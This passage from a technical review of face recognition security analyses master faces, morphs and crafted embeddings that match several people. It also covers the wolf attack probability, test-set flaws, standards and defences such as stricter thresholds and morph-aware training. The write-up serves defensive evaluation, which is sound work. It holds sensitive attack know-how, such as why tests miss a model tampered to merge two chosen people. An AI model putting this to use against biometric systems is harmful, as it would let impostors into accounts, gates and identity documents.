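The effect can be much larger at the strict thresholds that secure systems use. Dai and colleagues tested the same model before and after removing from a test collection everyone who seemed to be in the model's training data. At an FMR of one in a million, the share of genuine pairs that the model rejected rose from 1.38% to 19.14%. Removing the same number of people at random made no difference.

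Training pushes apart the people in the training data, so a test on those people contains too few very similar strangers. The threshold chosen from that test is then lower than new people would require. In this experiment, the threshold for an FMR of one in a million was 0.34 with people from the training data included and 0.53 without them. By the earlier limit of 1/t², one point could match up to eight unrelated people at the first threshold and up to three at the second. An operator who used the lower threshold would therefore be more exposed to group attacks as well as to ordinary impostors.

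Mislabelled photographs may account for part of this shift. The researchers found 603 pairs of supposedly different people with a similarity above 0.70 and merged them as duplicates, but duplicates with a lower similarity stayed in the test. In the cleaned collection, only about 51 pairs determine the threshold at an FMR of one in a million, so a few dozen remaining duplicates could raise that threshold considerably. The changes at higher FMRs are based on more pairs. For example, at an FMR of one in 10,000, removing the familiar people raised false rejections from 0.46% to 1.65%.

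### Harder pairs are still pairs

Researchers have built harder tests because models score so highly on LFW. The table shows how Wu, Tian and colleagues' 15 models performed on seven tests, including LFW and the team's own Hadrian and Eclipse.

| Test | What makes it difficult | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary news photographs | 99.73–99.82% |
| CFP-FP | One frontal view and one profile | 98.40–99.23% |
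| AgeDB-30 | About 30 years between photographs | 97.60–98.43% |
| CALFW | Large age gaps in genuine pairs | 95.97–96.18% |
| CPLFW | Large differences in pose | 92.95–95.05% |
| Hadrian | Beards | 90.20–95.65% |
| Eclipse | Very bright or very dark faces | 81.27–83.95% |

CALFW removes an age clue that makes LFW easier. In LFW, the average age gap between the two faces is about 5 years in genuine pairs and about 15 years in impostor pairs, so a system can reject some impostor pairs because one face looks much older than the other. In CALFW, the average gap is about 16 years for both kinds of pair.

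Hadrian and Eclipse use frontal portraits with plain backgrounds. In Hadrian, a genuine pair shows the same man with and without a full beard, while an impostor pair shows two different men who both have full beards. In Eclipse, a genuine pair shows the same person in a bright photograph and a dark one, while an impostor pair shows two different people in photographs that are both bright or both dark. The researchers used a recognition model to select difficult pairs. When they drew pairs from the same source at random, models scored 99.78% to 99.85%, so the selection caused the difficulty, not the type of photograph.

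These tests separate models better than LFW does, and their photographs come from a collection that the popular training sets do not use. A good score on their impostor pairs shows that a model can distinguish strangers who look alike in some respect, but not that the strangers' embeddings are twice the threshold angle apart, which would prevent a single face from matching both people.

A crafted face can match two people who look so different that even a mediocre model tells them apart. Appending the same number to every embedding and adjusting the threshold would not change verification accuracy on Hadrian and Eclipse, no matter how many people one point could then match.

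The similarity scores behind these tests could still be useful. If bearded men or overexposed faces have a high average similarity to each other, one point can match more of them. A single accuracy figure does not give that average. It also combines false matches with false rejections, so most of the errors behind a score of 82% on Eclipse could be failures to recognise the same person in different light.

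### Would millions of pairs be enough?

Larger tests than LFW measure the FMR over millions of pairs. The public benchmark IJB-C has 15.6 million impostor comparisons, and NIST reports results at an FMR of one in a million. Tests of this size avoid the rounding problem and estimate the risk from ordinary impostors much more accurately. They also encourage stricter thresholds, which reduce the number of people one face can match.

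The number of pairs overstates how much such a test can measure, because the same people appear in many pairs. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, note that researchers have often overlooked this dependence. Dai and colleagues measured it by repeatedly resampling the people in IJB-C. At an FMR of one in a million, the dataset's 15.6 million comparisons were equivalent to only about 2.7 million independent ones. That many would produce fewer than three independent false matches, while common rules of thumb require 10 or 30.

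A person who resembles many others causes particular trouble. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, considers a threshold chosen from a sample of m people, when the population may contain a "hub" who matches a share ρ of everyone else. To guarantee an FMR of at most α in all such populations, the threshold can be low enough for the hub to match with a probability of at most

(m + 2)α / (2ρ)

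in samples that do not include a hub. With 3,531 people (the size of IJB-C), a target of one in a million and a hub who matches 10% of the population, this is about 1.8%. The operator would thus have to set the threshold above the hub's scores almost every time, even though nothing in the sample gives a reason to. Khazem's proof covers only ordinary impostors, and the experiments used pictures of things like products, birds and cars. An attacker who makes a hub deliberately is a harder case, because that face cannot turn up in any sample of real people.

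Testing more people would reduce the sampling problem. Dai and colleagues built a test with 150,000 people and 11.2 billion pairs, which can measure an FMR of one in 100 million, but its results still depend heavily on which photographs it uses. At an FMR of one in a million, one model rejected 18.5% of genuine pairs when the researchers chose four photographs of each person at random, but only 0.85% when they took the first four on file.

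Even an exact FMR would not reveal these weaknesses. *Breaking High Confidence* estimates the thresholds of four open models at an FMR of one in a million, using a larger collection than LFW, which has too few impostor pairs. At these thresholds, which range from 0.52 to 0.55, one point can still match up to three unrelated people, although a random stranger would almost never match all three.

If the attacker's photographs have a similarity of only 0.7 to the ones on file, that limit falls to one. The reply is therefore right that a strict threshold protects against many group attacks, though it also rejects more genuine users. But the protection comes from the threshold, and two models with the same FMR can need very different thresholds, as in the earlier comparison of 128 and 512 dimensions.

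## What tests would reveal them?

Testers can reveal most of these weaknesses by measuring how many people the best possible attack face would match, instead of how many an average face matches. They need one measurement for whole populations and another for small groups, because a face that matches four chosen colleagues may match almost nobody else. Neither measurement would expose a model that someone has altered to mistake two particular people for each other, if the testers don't know who those people are.

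### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Researchers in voice recognition noticed long ago that a few people cause a large share of the errors. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *SHEEP, GOATS, LAMBS and WOLVES*, analysed results from a NIST evaluation and described four kinds of speaker:

- Sheep are ordinary users, whom the system recognises well.
- Goats are people whom the system often fails to recognise.
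- Lambs are easy to imitate, so the system is unusually likely to accept a random stranger as one of them.
- Wolves are good at passing for others, so the system is unusually likely to accept them as someone else.

To look for wolves, the researchers took the highest score that each recording reached against anyone else's voice, then averaged these scores for each speaker. They treated speakers as wolves if their averages were higher than chance would explain. A further test on 219 women ruled out chance at the 1% level, and similar tests confirmed that speakers also differ in how goat-like and lamb-like they are. Among 39 women with enough recordings, the most goat-like quarter accounted for 75% of the false rejections.

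Doddington and colleagues doubted that these were separate classes. They thought it more likely that speakers vary continuously and that some of the differences came from things like the type of phone.

In the voice data, being a wolf was only mildly correlated with being a lamb (0.26). But in a face recognition system that uses cosine similarity, the two are the same because the comparison is symmetric.

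Testers can start with a simple test that needs no attack. For each photograph in a large collection, they measure the share of other people it matches, then publish the largest share and the average. The results show how much an attacker could gain by choosing ordinary photographs well, but the test doesn't measure the risk from crafted faces.

### The wolf attack probability

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, extended the idea of a wolf to any input that a system can receive, including artificial ones. Their wolf attack probability (WAP) is the highest acceptance rate that any single input can reach:

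WAP = the maximum, over all inputs x, of the share of enrolled people whom x matches

The FMR is the average share of enrolled people that an ordinary face wrongly matches, so it can never exceed the WAP, which is the highest share that any input matches. Suppose a system has five enrolled people, and four strangers each try all five accounts. Three strangers match nobody and the fourth matches one person, so one of the 20 attempts succeeds and the FMR is 5%. If a crafted face matches three of the five people and no other input matches more, the WAP is 60%.

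The WAP also gives a lower bound on how many faces an attacker needs to match everyone in a population. No single face matches more than a fraction WAP of the population, so the attacker needs at least 1/WAP faces, which means at least two in the example.

Une and colleagues' examples include a fingerprint system that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. It accepts a print if at least 25 of the 40 minutiae on file match in position and direction. A fake with 40 randomly placed minutiae would succeed about once in 2¹¹¹ attempts. A fake with a minutia at each of the 400 possible positions would match every position, leaving only the directions to chance, and would succeed about once in 2²¹ (two million) attempts. A system could reject such a strange print outright, but Une and colleagues argue that testers should first measure the matching step without extra safeguards.

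Une and colleagues found an even stronger wolf for a method that compares finger veins. The method labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background. An image of only ambiguous pixels has no mismatches with anyone, so it matches every enrolled person at any threshold. They found this "universal wolf" only for the matching step, not for the complete system, which first has to extract the vein pattern from a picture.

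*Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (Inuma, Otsuka and Imai, 2009) calls a system δ-secure against wolf attacks if its wolf attack probability (WAP) is below a chosen level δ, such as 1%. A fixed threshold does not guarantee this, because inputs whose similarity scores vary more pass it more often.

The wolf attack probability (WAP) suits cases where the attacker does not know the victim, such as unlocking a found phone, but it is a poor measure of attacks on small groups. A face that matches only four chosen people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dataset is accepted as 4 of its 5,749 people, or 0.07%. That is below the false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% at which many systems operate, so a system can have a very low WAP and still be vulnerable to an attack on a four-person team.

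### Limits from below and from above

The WAP is at least as high as the acceptance rate of any attack face that testers find. But no search can show that a system is δ-secure, because a better search might succeed where that one failed. Nazari's search on CosFace, for example, missed better points.

A short calculation, which does not come from any of the papers cited here, gives a limit from above. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the enrolled embeddings. For any point x on the sphere, take the average of the squared cosines (x · eᵢ)², and let λ be the largest value that this average can reach. Principal component analysis, applied without first subtracting the mean, gives λ exactly. Each person whom x matches contributes at least t² to the sum of the squared cosines, and the sum is at most nλ. Therefore

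share of people matched by any one face ≤ λ/t²

The limit holds for every possible picture, because every picture's embedding is a point on the sphere. When the embeddings of n people are at right angles to each other, nλ is 1, which gives the earlier limit of 1/t² people.

If a model spread LFW's 5,749 people evenly over 512 dimensions, λ would be about 0.0033. At CosFace's strict threshold of 0.359, no face could match more than 2.6% of these people, or about 147. Real models have a higher λ. For FaceNet, the average cosine between strangers is about 0.05, and λ cannot be lower than that, so the limit at its strict threshold is at least 17%. If λ is greater than t², the limit is above 100% and is no use to the operator.

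Publishing this limit beside the best search result would show how much remains unknown. The limit applies only to the people whose embeddings were used to calculate it, so an operator would have to recalculate it as people enrol.

### Fixing the system before the test

Nazari proposes that developers publish two numbers alongside accuracy. One is the share of enrolled people whom the best attack point matches. The other is the largest group size at which one point matches everyone in more than half of randomly chosen groups. Both are useful, but they depend on choices that testers have to settle first.

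Testers should choose the face detector, the alignment and the threshold before searching for attack faces, and publish all three. If a developer later changes the alignment, the old results no longer apply, as Nazari's tests of CosFace showed.

Testers need enough impostor pairs to set the threshold reliably. A false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% requires about 370,000 pairs, by Fallahi and colleagues' calculation, and 0.01% requires about ten times as many. Testers should also publish the threshold as a cosine, because two models with the same FMR can have very different limits on the number of people one face can match.

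### Coverage compared with ordinary faces

A coverage figure means little without the number of faces and the FMR. With Q faces, ordinary photographs match at most about Q × FMR of a population, so testers can report

gain = coverage / (Q × FMR)

Two results from Friedlander and colleagues show why gain and coverage both matter. The gain was almost ten on MagFace and only two on FaceNet, but the attack was far more dangerous on FaceNet, where coverage was 70%, compared with 8.6% on MagFace. FaceNet's gain was low because its lax threshold already let ordinary faces match many people, and coverage cannot exceed 100%.

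Random photographs are also a weak comparison, because an attacker can choose effective ones. Testers should run the same search over ordinary photographs and report the coverage of the best Q photographs. If crafted faces achieve little more coverage, the problem lies in how the model distributes real faces, and software that detects artificial images would not solve it.

### An exact test for small groups

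Nazari's joint-threshold test uses a search, so a failure could mean that no covering point exists or that the search missed it. For a full match, testers can remove this doubt by calculating the shortest distance from the centre of the sphere to any weighted average of the group's embeddings. This is a standard quadratic programming problem with an exact solution. If the distance is at least t, the group has a covering point; otherwise, no attack can match everyone in the group.

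Testers can then plot how the share of groups that have a covering point changes with N, and compare the curve with the limit of 1/t² for unrelated people.

Tests can start with random groups from LFW, but they should also include groups like the ones the system will serve, because people who resemble each other are easier to cover. An operator can go further and test the actual staff using only their stored embeddings, without making an attack image.

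### New people and new photographs

Nazari searched for attack points on the same LFW people later used to score them. This test is reasonable for an operator who wants to know whether an attacker with the staff's photographs could succeed, but it overstates the danger from an attacker who doesn't know the victims. In Friedlander and colleagues' test of ElasticFace, coverage roughly halved on people left out of the search.

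Paik and colleagues separated the two stages by searching on 93,431 people from the training collection MS1MV3 and scoring the results on two other collections, LFW and CASIA-WebFace. But different collections can contain the same celebrities, as LFW and an earlier version of MS1MV3 do, so testers who use separate datasets still need to check for shared people.

In a small-group test, testers should also compute the covering point from one photograph of each person and score it against a different one. LFW has 1,680 people with at least two photographs, enough for 420 non-overlapping groups of four. The success rate would probably be much lower than Nazari's, because a covering point is often only just close enough to each member.

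### An unseen model

An attack that works only on the model used to prepare it is dangerous mainly when that model leaks or is public. Testers can measure the wider danger by preparing faces on one model and trying them on others. Paik and colleagues chose their models so that each target differed from the attacker's model in at least two of three respects: network design, training method and training photographs.

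The table gives their results on LFW at an FMR of 0.01%, with the gain over Q × FMR in brackets. They made the faces on an ArcFace model and did not adapt them to the targets.

| Model under attack | 5 faces | 30 faces |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own ArcFace model | 0.322% (6.4) | 2.071% (6.9) |
| ArcFace with other training photographs | 0.180% (3.6) | 1.415% (4.7) |
| ElasticFace | 0.090% (1.8) | 1.183% (3.9) |
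| AdaFace | 0.090% (1.8) | 1.080% (3.6) |
| Commercial service | 0.039% (0.8) | 0.468% (1.6) |

With 30 faces, the attack kept more than half of its coverage on all three open models, but with five faces it did so only on the other ArcFace model. A test with a single value of Q could therefore overstate or understate how well an attack carries over to other models.

Testing one unseen model is not enough either, because a tester who tried only the commercial service with five faces would have concluded the attack was useless.

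### Points, image files and printed faces

Nazari regards the coverage of points on the sphere as the fundamental measure, because better image generators may eventually produce pictures for points that current ones cannot. That is a good reason to publish the coverage figure, but the finger-vein example shows the risk of treating it as the success rate of a real attack.

Testers should separately report the coverage of the points, of image files that pass the face detector, and of printed or displayed faces shown to a real camera with the liveness check on. The first result describes the model, the second matters for websites that accept uploads, and the third matters for phones and gates. In one of Nazari's tests of AdaFace-IR101, the first figure was three times the second.

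### How many trials are enough?

If an attack succeeds in all n independent trials, the lowest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

Nazari tested five groups at each size. For n = 5, p is 55%, just enough to show that more than half of such groups have a covering point. One failure would lower p to 34%, so five trials can support Nazari's proposed measure only if all of them succeed.

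The next table gives the number of trials needed for stronger claims.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Success rate above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Success rate above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance, because stopping after a run of good results would inflate the apparent success rate. To claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, they need 299 trials without a success, and the claim applies only to the attack they tried.

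The trials are independent only if the groups share no members. LFW has enough people for 299 separate groups of four (1,196 people), but only 143 separate groups of 40. If all 143 had a covering point, the result would support a success rate above 97.9%.

Testing coverage requires many people because ordinary faces match so few. At an FMR of 0.01%, five ordinary faces match about 0.05% of people, or three of the 5,749 in LFW. If crafted faces matched twice as many, testers would need to compare the faces with about 18,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at 95% confidence. Detecting a fivefold gain would take about 2,200 people. At an FMR of 0.001%, testers would need ten times as many people in both cases, so LFW is too small to reliably detect even a fivefold gain.

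Chance also affects the search for attack faces. Paik and colleagues ran part of their attack 30 times and reported the average and the spread. For a security test, the best run matters more than the average, because an attacker can also repeat the search. Testers should choose the best run by its results on the people used in the search, then score it once on new people. Choosing it by its score on the new people would overstate its success.

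### Robustness tests with one target

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best-known tests of how well face recognition systems resist altered images. RobFR tests a model against a range of digital attacks, and FACESEC varies the attacker's knowledge, the type of alteration and the defence.

Tremoço and colleagues' challenge, held at a 2025 biometrics conference, had one track for detecting altered images and another for recognising people despite the alterations. The organisers prepared their attacks on a public ArcFace model that was not among the systems tested, which imitates an attacker without access to the target system. The private test set had 11,000 clean image pairs, 100,000 pairs of different people, 44,000 attempts to avoid recognition and 220,000 attempts at impersonation. But each impersonation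 attempt targeted only one person, so the test could not show whether one image would match several people.

The definition of robustness in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) shows the gap more precisely. A system is robust on a pair of images, x, if no altered version within a distance ε of x leads to the wrong decision. Its overall robustness is the share of pairs for which this holds.

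The definition allows a different alteration for each pair. If an attacker wants to pass for four people, a system that accepts four separate images, one for each person, gets the same score as a system that accepts one image as all four. The limit ε also excludes many master faces, because an image generator can produce them without altering a photograph.

Zhang and Sun prepared in advance a set of altered images that cause errors in many models, so a tester only has to run the system on the set and count the errors. This is more than 200 times faster than searching for new attacks on each system, and a secret random seed can vary the set so that developers cannot train against it. A similar set of master faces could let a buyer check coverage without expertise in attacks.

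The result would be only a lower limit, and the set of attack faces would quickly become outdated, as the master faces of 2020 and 2021 did. Passing such a test would show only that a system resists old attack faces.

### What the standards cover

Paik and colleagues note that standards from NIST and the international bodies ISO and IEC use the zero-effort impostor as the baseline and emphasise the false match rate (FMR). Some newer documents go further.

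ISO/IEC 19792, *General principles, requirements and guidance for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2025), lists "synthesized wolf biometric samples" among both the threats evaluators should consider and the vulnerabilities they should assess. The idea is not new to standards, since Une and colleagues quote a definition of a wolf from a 2006 draft. But the document sets out principles and, by design, leaves the concrete methods to others, so two evaluators could search for wolves with very different effort and both claim to have followed it.

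The same document relies on other standards for measurements, mainly ISO/IEC 19795-1 for recognition performance and the ISO/IEC 30107 series for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a mask or a printed face. Tests for presentation attacks are relevant to master faces because a system that detects a print will reject it no matter how many people it matches. These tests do not help when the attacker uploads a file or has already placed a crafted photograph in the records.

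ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) covers recognition performance in its second part, which excludes presentation attacks other than ordinary impostor attempts. It has been under periodic review since October 2025, and the review would be a good time to add a measure of coverage.

### A standard test for shared photographs

The standard closest to a group test is ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). It defines a multiple identity attack as a morphing attack meant to obtain an identity document that several people can use.

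Its main measure is the morphing attack potential (MAP), a table with one row for each number of attempts r and one column for each number of recognition systems c:

MAP[r, c] = the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least r attempts on at least c systems

Suppose testers compare 100 morphs with four new photographs of each contributor on three systems. If 80 morphs match both people at least once on at least one system, MAP[1, 1] is 80%. If only 20 match both people in all four attempts on all three systems, MAP[4, 3] is 20%. The first figure matters to a criminal who can choose the gate and try again, and the second to one who gets a single try at an unknown gate.

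This measure includes new photographs and several models, two controls that Nazari's small-group test lacks. The standard also extends it to morphs with more than two contributors. Testers could use the same table for a crafted face shown to the camera, replacing the morph with that face and the contributors with the people it should match.

ISO/IEC 20059 also lets testers measure a morph detector's miss rate only on morphs that reach a chosen MAP. Otherwise, a detector could score well by catching poor morphs that would never have matched both people.

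The standard applies to manipulated images, so it does not cover every shared record. It classes changes to a person's appearance before the photograph, such as make-up, as presentation attacks. An insider who wears a printed patch at enrolment, as in Wu and colleagues' UniID attack, would therefore fall under the 30107 series. The standard also states that its evaluation of resistance is not a security evaluation.

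NIST's morph evaluation tests whether two people match one stored image. Tremoço and colleagues write that NIST's face evaluation does not explicitly address attacks with altered images, which is fair for attacks at the camera but leaves out the morph evaluation.

### A tampered model and two unknown people

None of these tests would reliably expose a model altered to match two chosen people with each other. The alteration hardly affects anyone else, so the FMR, the coverage and the small-group curve would stay almost the same.

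Testing more people does not solve the problem. Suppose the two people live in a country of 10 million, and the testers use photographs of 150,000 residents chosen at random. The chance that the test includes both people is 0.015², or about 1 in 4,400. For a 95% chance, the testers would need photographs of 97.5% of the population. A shattered identity is easier to find because the test needs only one person, with two photographs, but the chance with 150,000 residents is still 1.5%.

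Even if the test included both people, the testers might discard the evidence. A merged pair looks like one person photographed under two names, a common labelling mistake in large collections. Dai and colleagues merged hundreds of very similar pairs as duplicates when they cleaned their test data. Testers who did the same with a tampered model would also merge the two chosen people. Checking such pairs with a second model from a different supplier would help distinguish labelling mistakes from tampering.

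General security evaluations may be better suited to finding altered model files. ISO/IEC 19792 leaves out weaknesses common to all computer systems, such as unprotected records and decisions that an attacker can change, and refers evaluators to general methods for those.

Khan and colleagues' comparison of two layers avoids the sampling problem differently. It can run each time the system compares two faces, so testers do not have to guess which two people the attacker chose. When one of them tries to use the other's passport, the gate receives the pair of photographs that the test set lacked.

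## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

No single defence stops every kind of group attack. On accurate models, a stricter threshold greatly reduces the number of people one face can match, while rejecting almost no additional genuine users. Supervised photography at enrolment keeps most shared photographs out of the records, and a second factor, such as a badge, prevents an outsider from getting in with a false match alone. Training models to resist these attacks has so far added little protection beyond what a stricter threshold provides.

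### A stricter threshold

The table shows how many genuine pairs Nazari's models rejected on LFW at the lax and strict thresholds. The last two columns repeat the size of the largest group of unrelated people that one point can match at each threshold.

| Model | FNMR, lax | FNMR, strict | Largest group, lax | Largest group, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.87% | 0.97% | 19 | 7 |
| CosFace | 0.80% | 0.83% | 24 | 7 |
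| AdaFace-IR101 | 0.80% | 0.83% | 28 | 10 |
| AdaFace-ViT | 0.60% | 0.60% | 21 | 10 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 6.5% | 12.0% | 4 | 3 |

For the four models with angular margins, the strict threshold rejected at most three more of LFW's 3,000 genuine pairs. Three pairs are compatible with a true increase in the false rejection rate of up to about 0.3 percentage points, which is still a small drawback for cutting the largest group by more than half. With FaceNet, the strict threshold would reject far more genuine users and reduce the risk far less, so an operator who still runs it would do better to replace the model.

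A stricter threshold also works well against morphs. *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) compared morphs made from high-quality portraits with less controlled photographs of the people in the morphs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the level that Frontex recommends for border gates, 100-layer versions of ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace accepted 75% to 77% of attempts to use a morph. At 0.01% they accepted 56% to 60%, and at 0.001% only 25% to 32%. All three models rejected almost no genuine pairs at any of these rates.

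The estimate for the strictest setting is based on only about 20 false matches in roughly two million comparisons, so it is imprecise. But the results suggest that gates with good cameras and modern models could use a much stricter threshold than Frontex recommends.

### Ruling out two-person matches

To stop any face from matching two unrelated people, an operator would need a threshold above 0.707, or an angle below 45°. The error rates published by Andrews and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many genuine pairs this would reject. The estimate assumes that the angles between strangers follow a bell curve around 90°, with a spread of about 10° for the model with 128 numbers and 7° for the two with 256. Each published FMR then corresponds to an angle, and the FNMR at that angle gives a point on the distribution of genuine pairs. Fitting a second bell curve to those points implies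 that a 45° threshold would reject about 52%, 83% or 94% of genuine pairs, depending on the model.

Those models date from 2019 or earlier, and the photographs came from the web. But genuine pairs in LFW have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to 0.72 in newer models, so a threshold of 0.71 would probably still reject around half of them.

A threshold of about 0.5 is a more realistic target. It is enough to block the midpoint between two unrelated people when the attacker's photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the ones on file. The same estimate gives an FNMR of 15% to 48% for the web photographs at this threshold, but the rate should be much lower for frontal portraits.

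This protection does not cover people who resemble each other. If two people's embeddings have a cosine of 0.2, the midpoint reaches about 0.58 and passes.

### A separate threshold for each face

With a fixed threshold, a face that resembles many people matches many people. Inuma and colleagues proposed setting a separate threshold for each face presented to the system. The system works out how similar the face is to the whole population, then chooses the lowest threshold at which fewer than a share δ of people match. This keeps the wolf attack probability, the largest share of people that any one input can match, below δ.

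With δ at 0.1%, for example, no face could match more than five of LFW's 5,749 people. Nazari's best point for CosFace matched about 535 people at a fixed threshold, so it would lose at least 530 of those matches.

The proof requires knowing how similar every possible input is to every person. A real system would have to estimate this from a reference set of faces, called a cohort. With 10,000 people in the cohort and δ at 0.1%, the ten people most similar to the input determine the threshold. Comparing one embedding with 10,000 others is quick, but the estimate is good only if the cohort resembles the people enrolled.

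Inuma and colleagues also describe a simpler version for similarity scores that follow a bell curve. Converted from distances to cosines, the threshold for input x is

tₓ = μₓ + zσₓ

where μₓ and σₓ are the mean and standard deviation of the input's similarity to other people, and z is the same for everyone. If the scores do follow a bell curve, every input matches the same share of people, so a master face has no advantage over an ordinary one. An earlier rule for iris recognition by John Daugman adjusts the threshold only for the number of usable bits in the two images. Inuma and colleagues consider it an improvement on a fixed threshold but not a guarantee against wolves.

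### Score normalisation

The simpler version is equivalent to T-norm, which researchers have long used to correct for differences between individuals. T-norm compares the presented face with a cohort, subtracts the mean of those cohort scores from the face's original score and divides by their standard deviation. Z-norm does the same but compares the enrolled photograph with a cohort. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) applies both methods to face recognition, including versions that compare each person only with a cohort from the same demographic group. It uses them to make scores more comparable between groups, so it does not establish how well normalisation resists crafted faces.

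A numerical example suggests that T-norm would stop only the strongest master faces. Suppose an ordinary face has a mean cosine of 0 with strangers and a standard deviation of 0.1. An FMR of 0.1% then requires a threshold of 0.31. If a crafted face has a cosine of 0.5 with 17% of people and is ordinary to the rest, its higher mean and standard deviation raise its threshold to 0.73, so it no longer matches any of that 17%. But if it has a cosine of 0.5 with only 1% of people, its threshold rises only to 0.35, and it still matches that 1%, which is ten times the intended share.

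Faces of the second kind are the more likely threat to newer models. Counting how many cohort members match a face would detect them, but using the mean and standard deviation would not.

Both methods may also shift errors onto particular groups. Older people, women and some ethnic groups tend to resemble more people in the embedding space, so their thresholds would rise. They would face fewer false matches but more false rejections.

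### Requiring the closest match

Setting a separate threshold for each face does little against an attack on four chosen colleagues. The point that covers all four is no closer to the rest of the population than an ordinary face is, so its threshold hardly changes.

A system with many enrolled people could also require the claimed person to be the closest match among everyone enrolled, though none of the studies cited here tested this. An image can have only one closest match, so it could pass as only one person, however many covering points exist. An honest user would fail this test only if another person's record were closer to their face than their own, as might happen with twins.

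If a system rejects any face that matches more than one record, an attacker could still impersonate each colleague with a separate image. The rule also requires comparing the face with the whole database at every login, and it doesn't protect a phone with one owner. Two people who share a record would also pass, unless the second person had a record of their own as well.

Operators can check stored records in a similar way. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) scans the contents of search systems for items crafted to rank among the top results for many queries. The same kind of scan on enrolled photographs could find one that matches an unusually large share of a cohort, like the altered photographs that matched 99% of people on one older model. It would miss a morph of two people, because the morph matches only one more person than it should.

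### Training on morphs

Ibsen and colleagues tried to keep morphs away from the people in them. They added a small neural network that converts an existing model's embedding into a new one, and trained it on sets of four images: a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, a photograph n of a stranger, and a morph b that includes the first person. With d for distance, the training minimises

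max(0, d(a, p) + margin − min(d(a, n), d(a, b)))

The method, called TetraLoss, draws the two genuine photographs together and pushes away the stranger or the morph, whichever is closer. Another version, labelled "morphs only" in the table, leaves out the stranger. The results are for the 100-layer ArcFace at FMRs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

| Training | Morph attempts accepted | Genuine pairs rejected |
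|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% / 58% / 28% | about 0% at all three |
| TetraLoss | 27% / 14% / 6% | 1% / 3% / 10% |
| Morphs only | 8% / 3% / 1% | 17% / 36% / 56% |

At the same FMR, TetraLoss greatly reduces the number of successful morph attempts. However, the original model at an FMR of 0.001% accepts about as many morphs as TetraLoss does at 0.1%, while rejecting no more genuine users and admitting a hundredth as many ordinary impostors. TetraLoss is therefore useful mainly to an operator who wants to accept well under 28% of morphs, and even then an even stricter threshold on the original model might work as well. Ibsen and colleagues did not test the original model below an FMR of 0.001%.

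The researchers trained on morphs from two programs and tested on morphs from two others, so the method works on morphs from unfamiliar software. But all four programs blend photographs using facial landmarks, and newer morphs often come from image generators.

Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *MorphGuard*, included generated morphs in their tests and found a much smaller effect. Their model has two classification layers during training. For a morph of two people, one layer is trained to identify the first person and the other to identify the second. Training uses a different margin for morphs than for ordinary photographs. At a threshold that rejects 1% of genuine pairs, 82% to 89% of morphs matched both people when the margins were equal, depending on the type of morph. With the best of the margins tested, 76% to 86% did.

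Retraining an existing model in this way reduced the share of successful morphs in five of twelve comparisons and increased it in seven. The models were also much less accurate than current ones, rejecting 9% to 13% of LFW's genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would affect a strong model.

*Quadruplet Loss For Improving the Robustness to Face Morphing Attacks* (2024) also trains on sets of four images that include morphs. All three methods teach a model to recognise certain kinds of picture, but they do not remove the points between two people's embeddings. An attacker who has the model could therefore look for a different picture whose embedding falls there.

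### Tighter clusters and more even spacing

Clustering each person's photographs more tightly helps only if operators raise the threshold accordingly. If the typical cosine between two photographs of the same person rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and the threshold stayed at 0.36, an attacker working from other photographs of the targets could match six unrelated people instead of three. Raising the threshold to 0.71 would limit the attacker to one.

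Spacing people's embeddings more evenly should reduce how many people a master face can match, although it would not protect small groups. In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that dense regions come partly from training photographs with too few people of some ages and too many of one sex. They recommended a more balanced set of photographs and a training objective that spreads embeddings uniformly, but did not train a model to test this hypothesis. Their only direct evidence is that one network resisted more master faces when it was trained on a larger collection, though it was still vulnerable.

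### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, a model learns from images altered to fool it. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured how far each pixel has to change before a model mistakes one person for another. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, one standard attack typically needed a change of about one level on ordinary models and 10 to 13 levels on adversarially trained models. But the adversarially trained models were only 85% to 91% accurate on LFW. Simpler defences, such as compressing the image first, kept accuracy above 99% but raised the necessary change to at most five levels.

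Few operators would accept at least twenty times as many errors for this protection. Kilany and Mahfouz add that models trained against some attacks remain vulnerable to others. Each attack by Yang and colleagues had one target, and their results do not cover morphs or generated master faces.

### Defences around the model

The remaining defences leave the embeddings alone and restrict what an attacker can do with them. The table shows where each one helps.

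| Defence | Crafted face for a chosen group | Master face | Shared record | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Little help | Helps | No help | No help |
| Noise in returned scores | Helps if the attacker lacks the model | Helps if the attacker lacks the model | Helps if the attacker lacks the model | No help |
| Supervised photograph on file | No help | No help | Stops most | No help |
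| Detection of fakes at the camera | Stops some prints and screens | Stops some prints and screens | No help | No help |
| Second factor | Stops attackers without it | Stops attackers without it | No help | Little help |
| Check of the model file | No help | No help | No help | Detects later changes |

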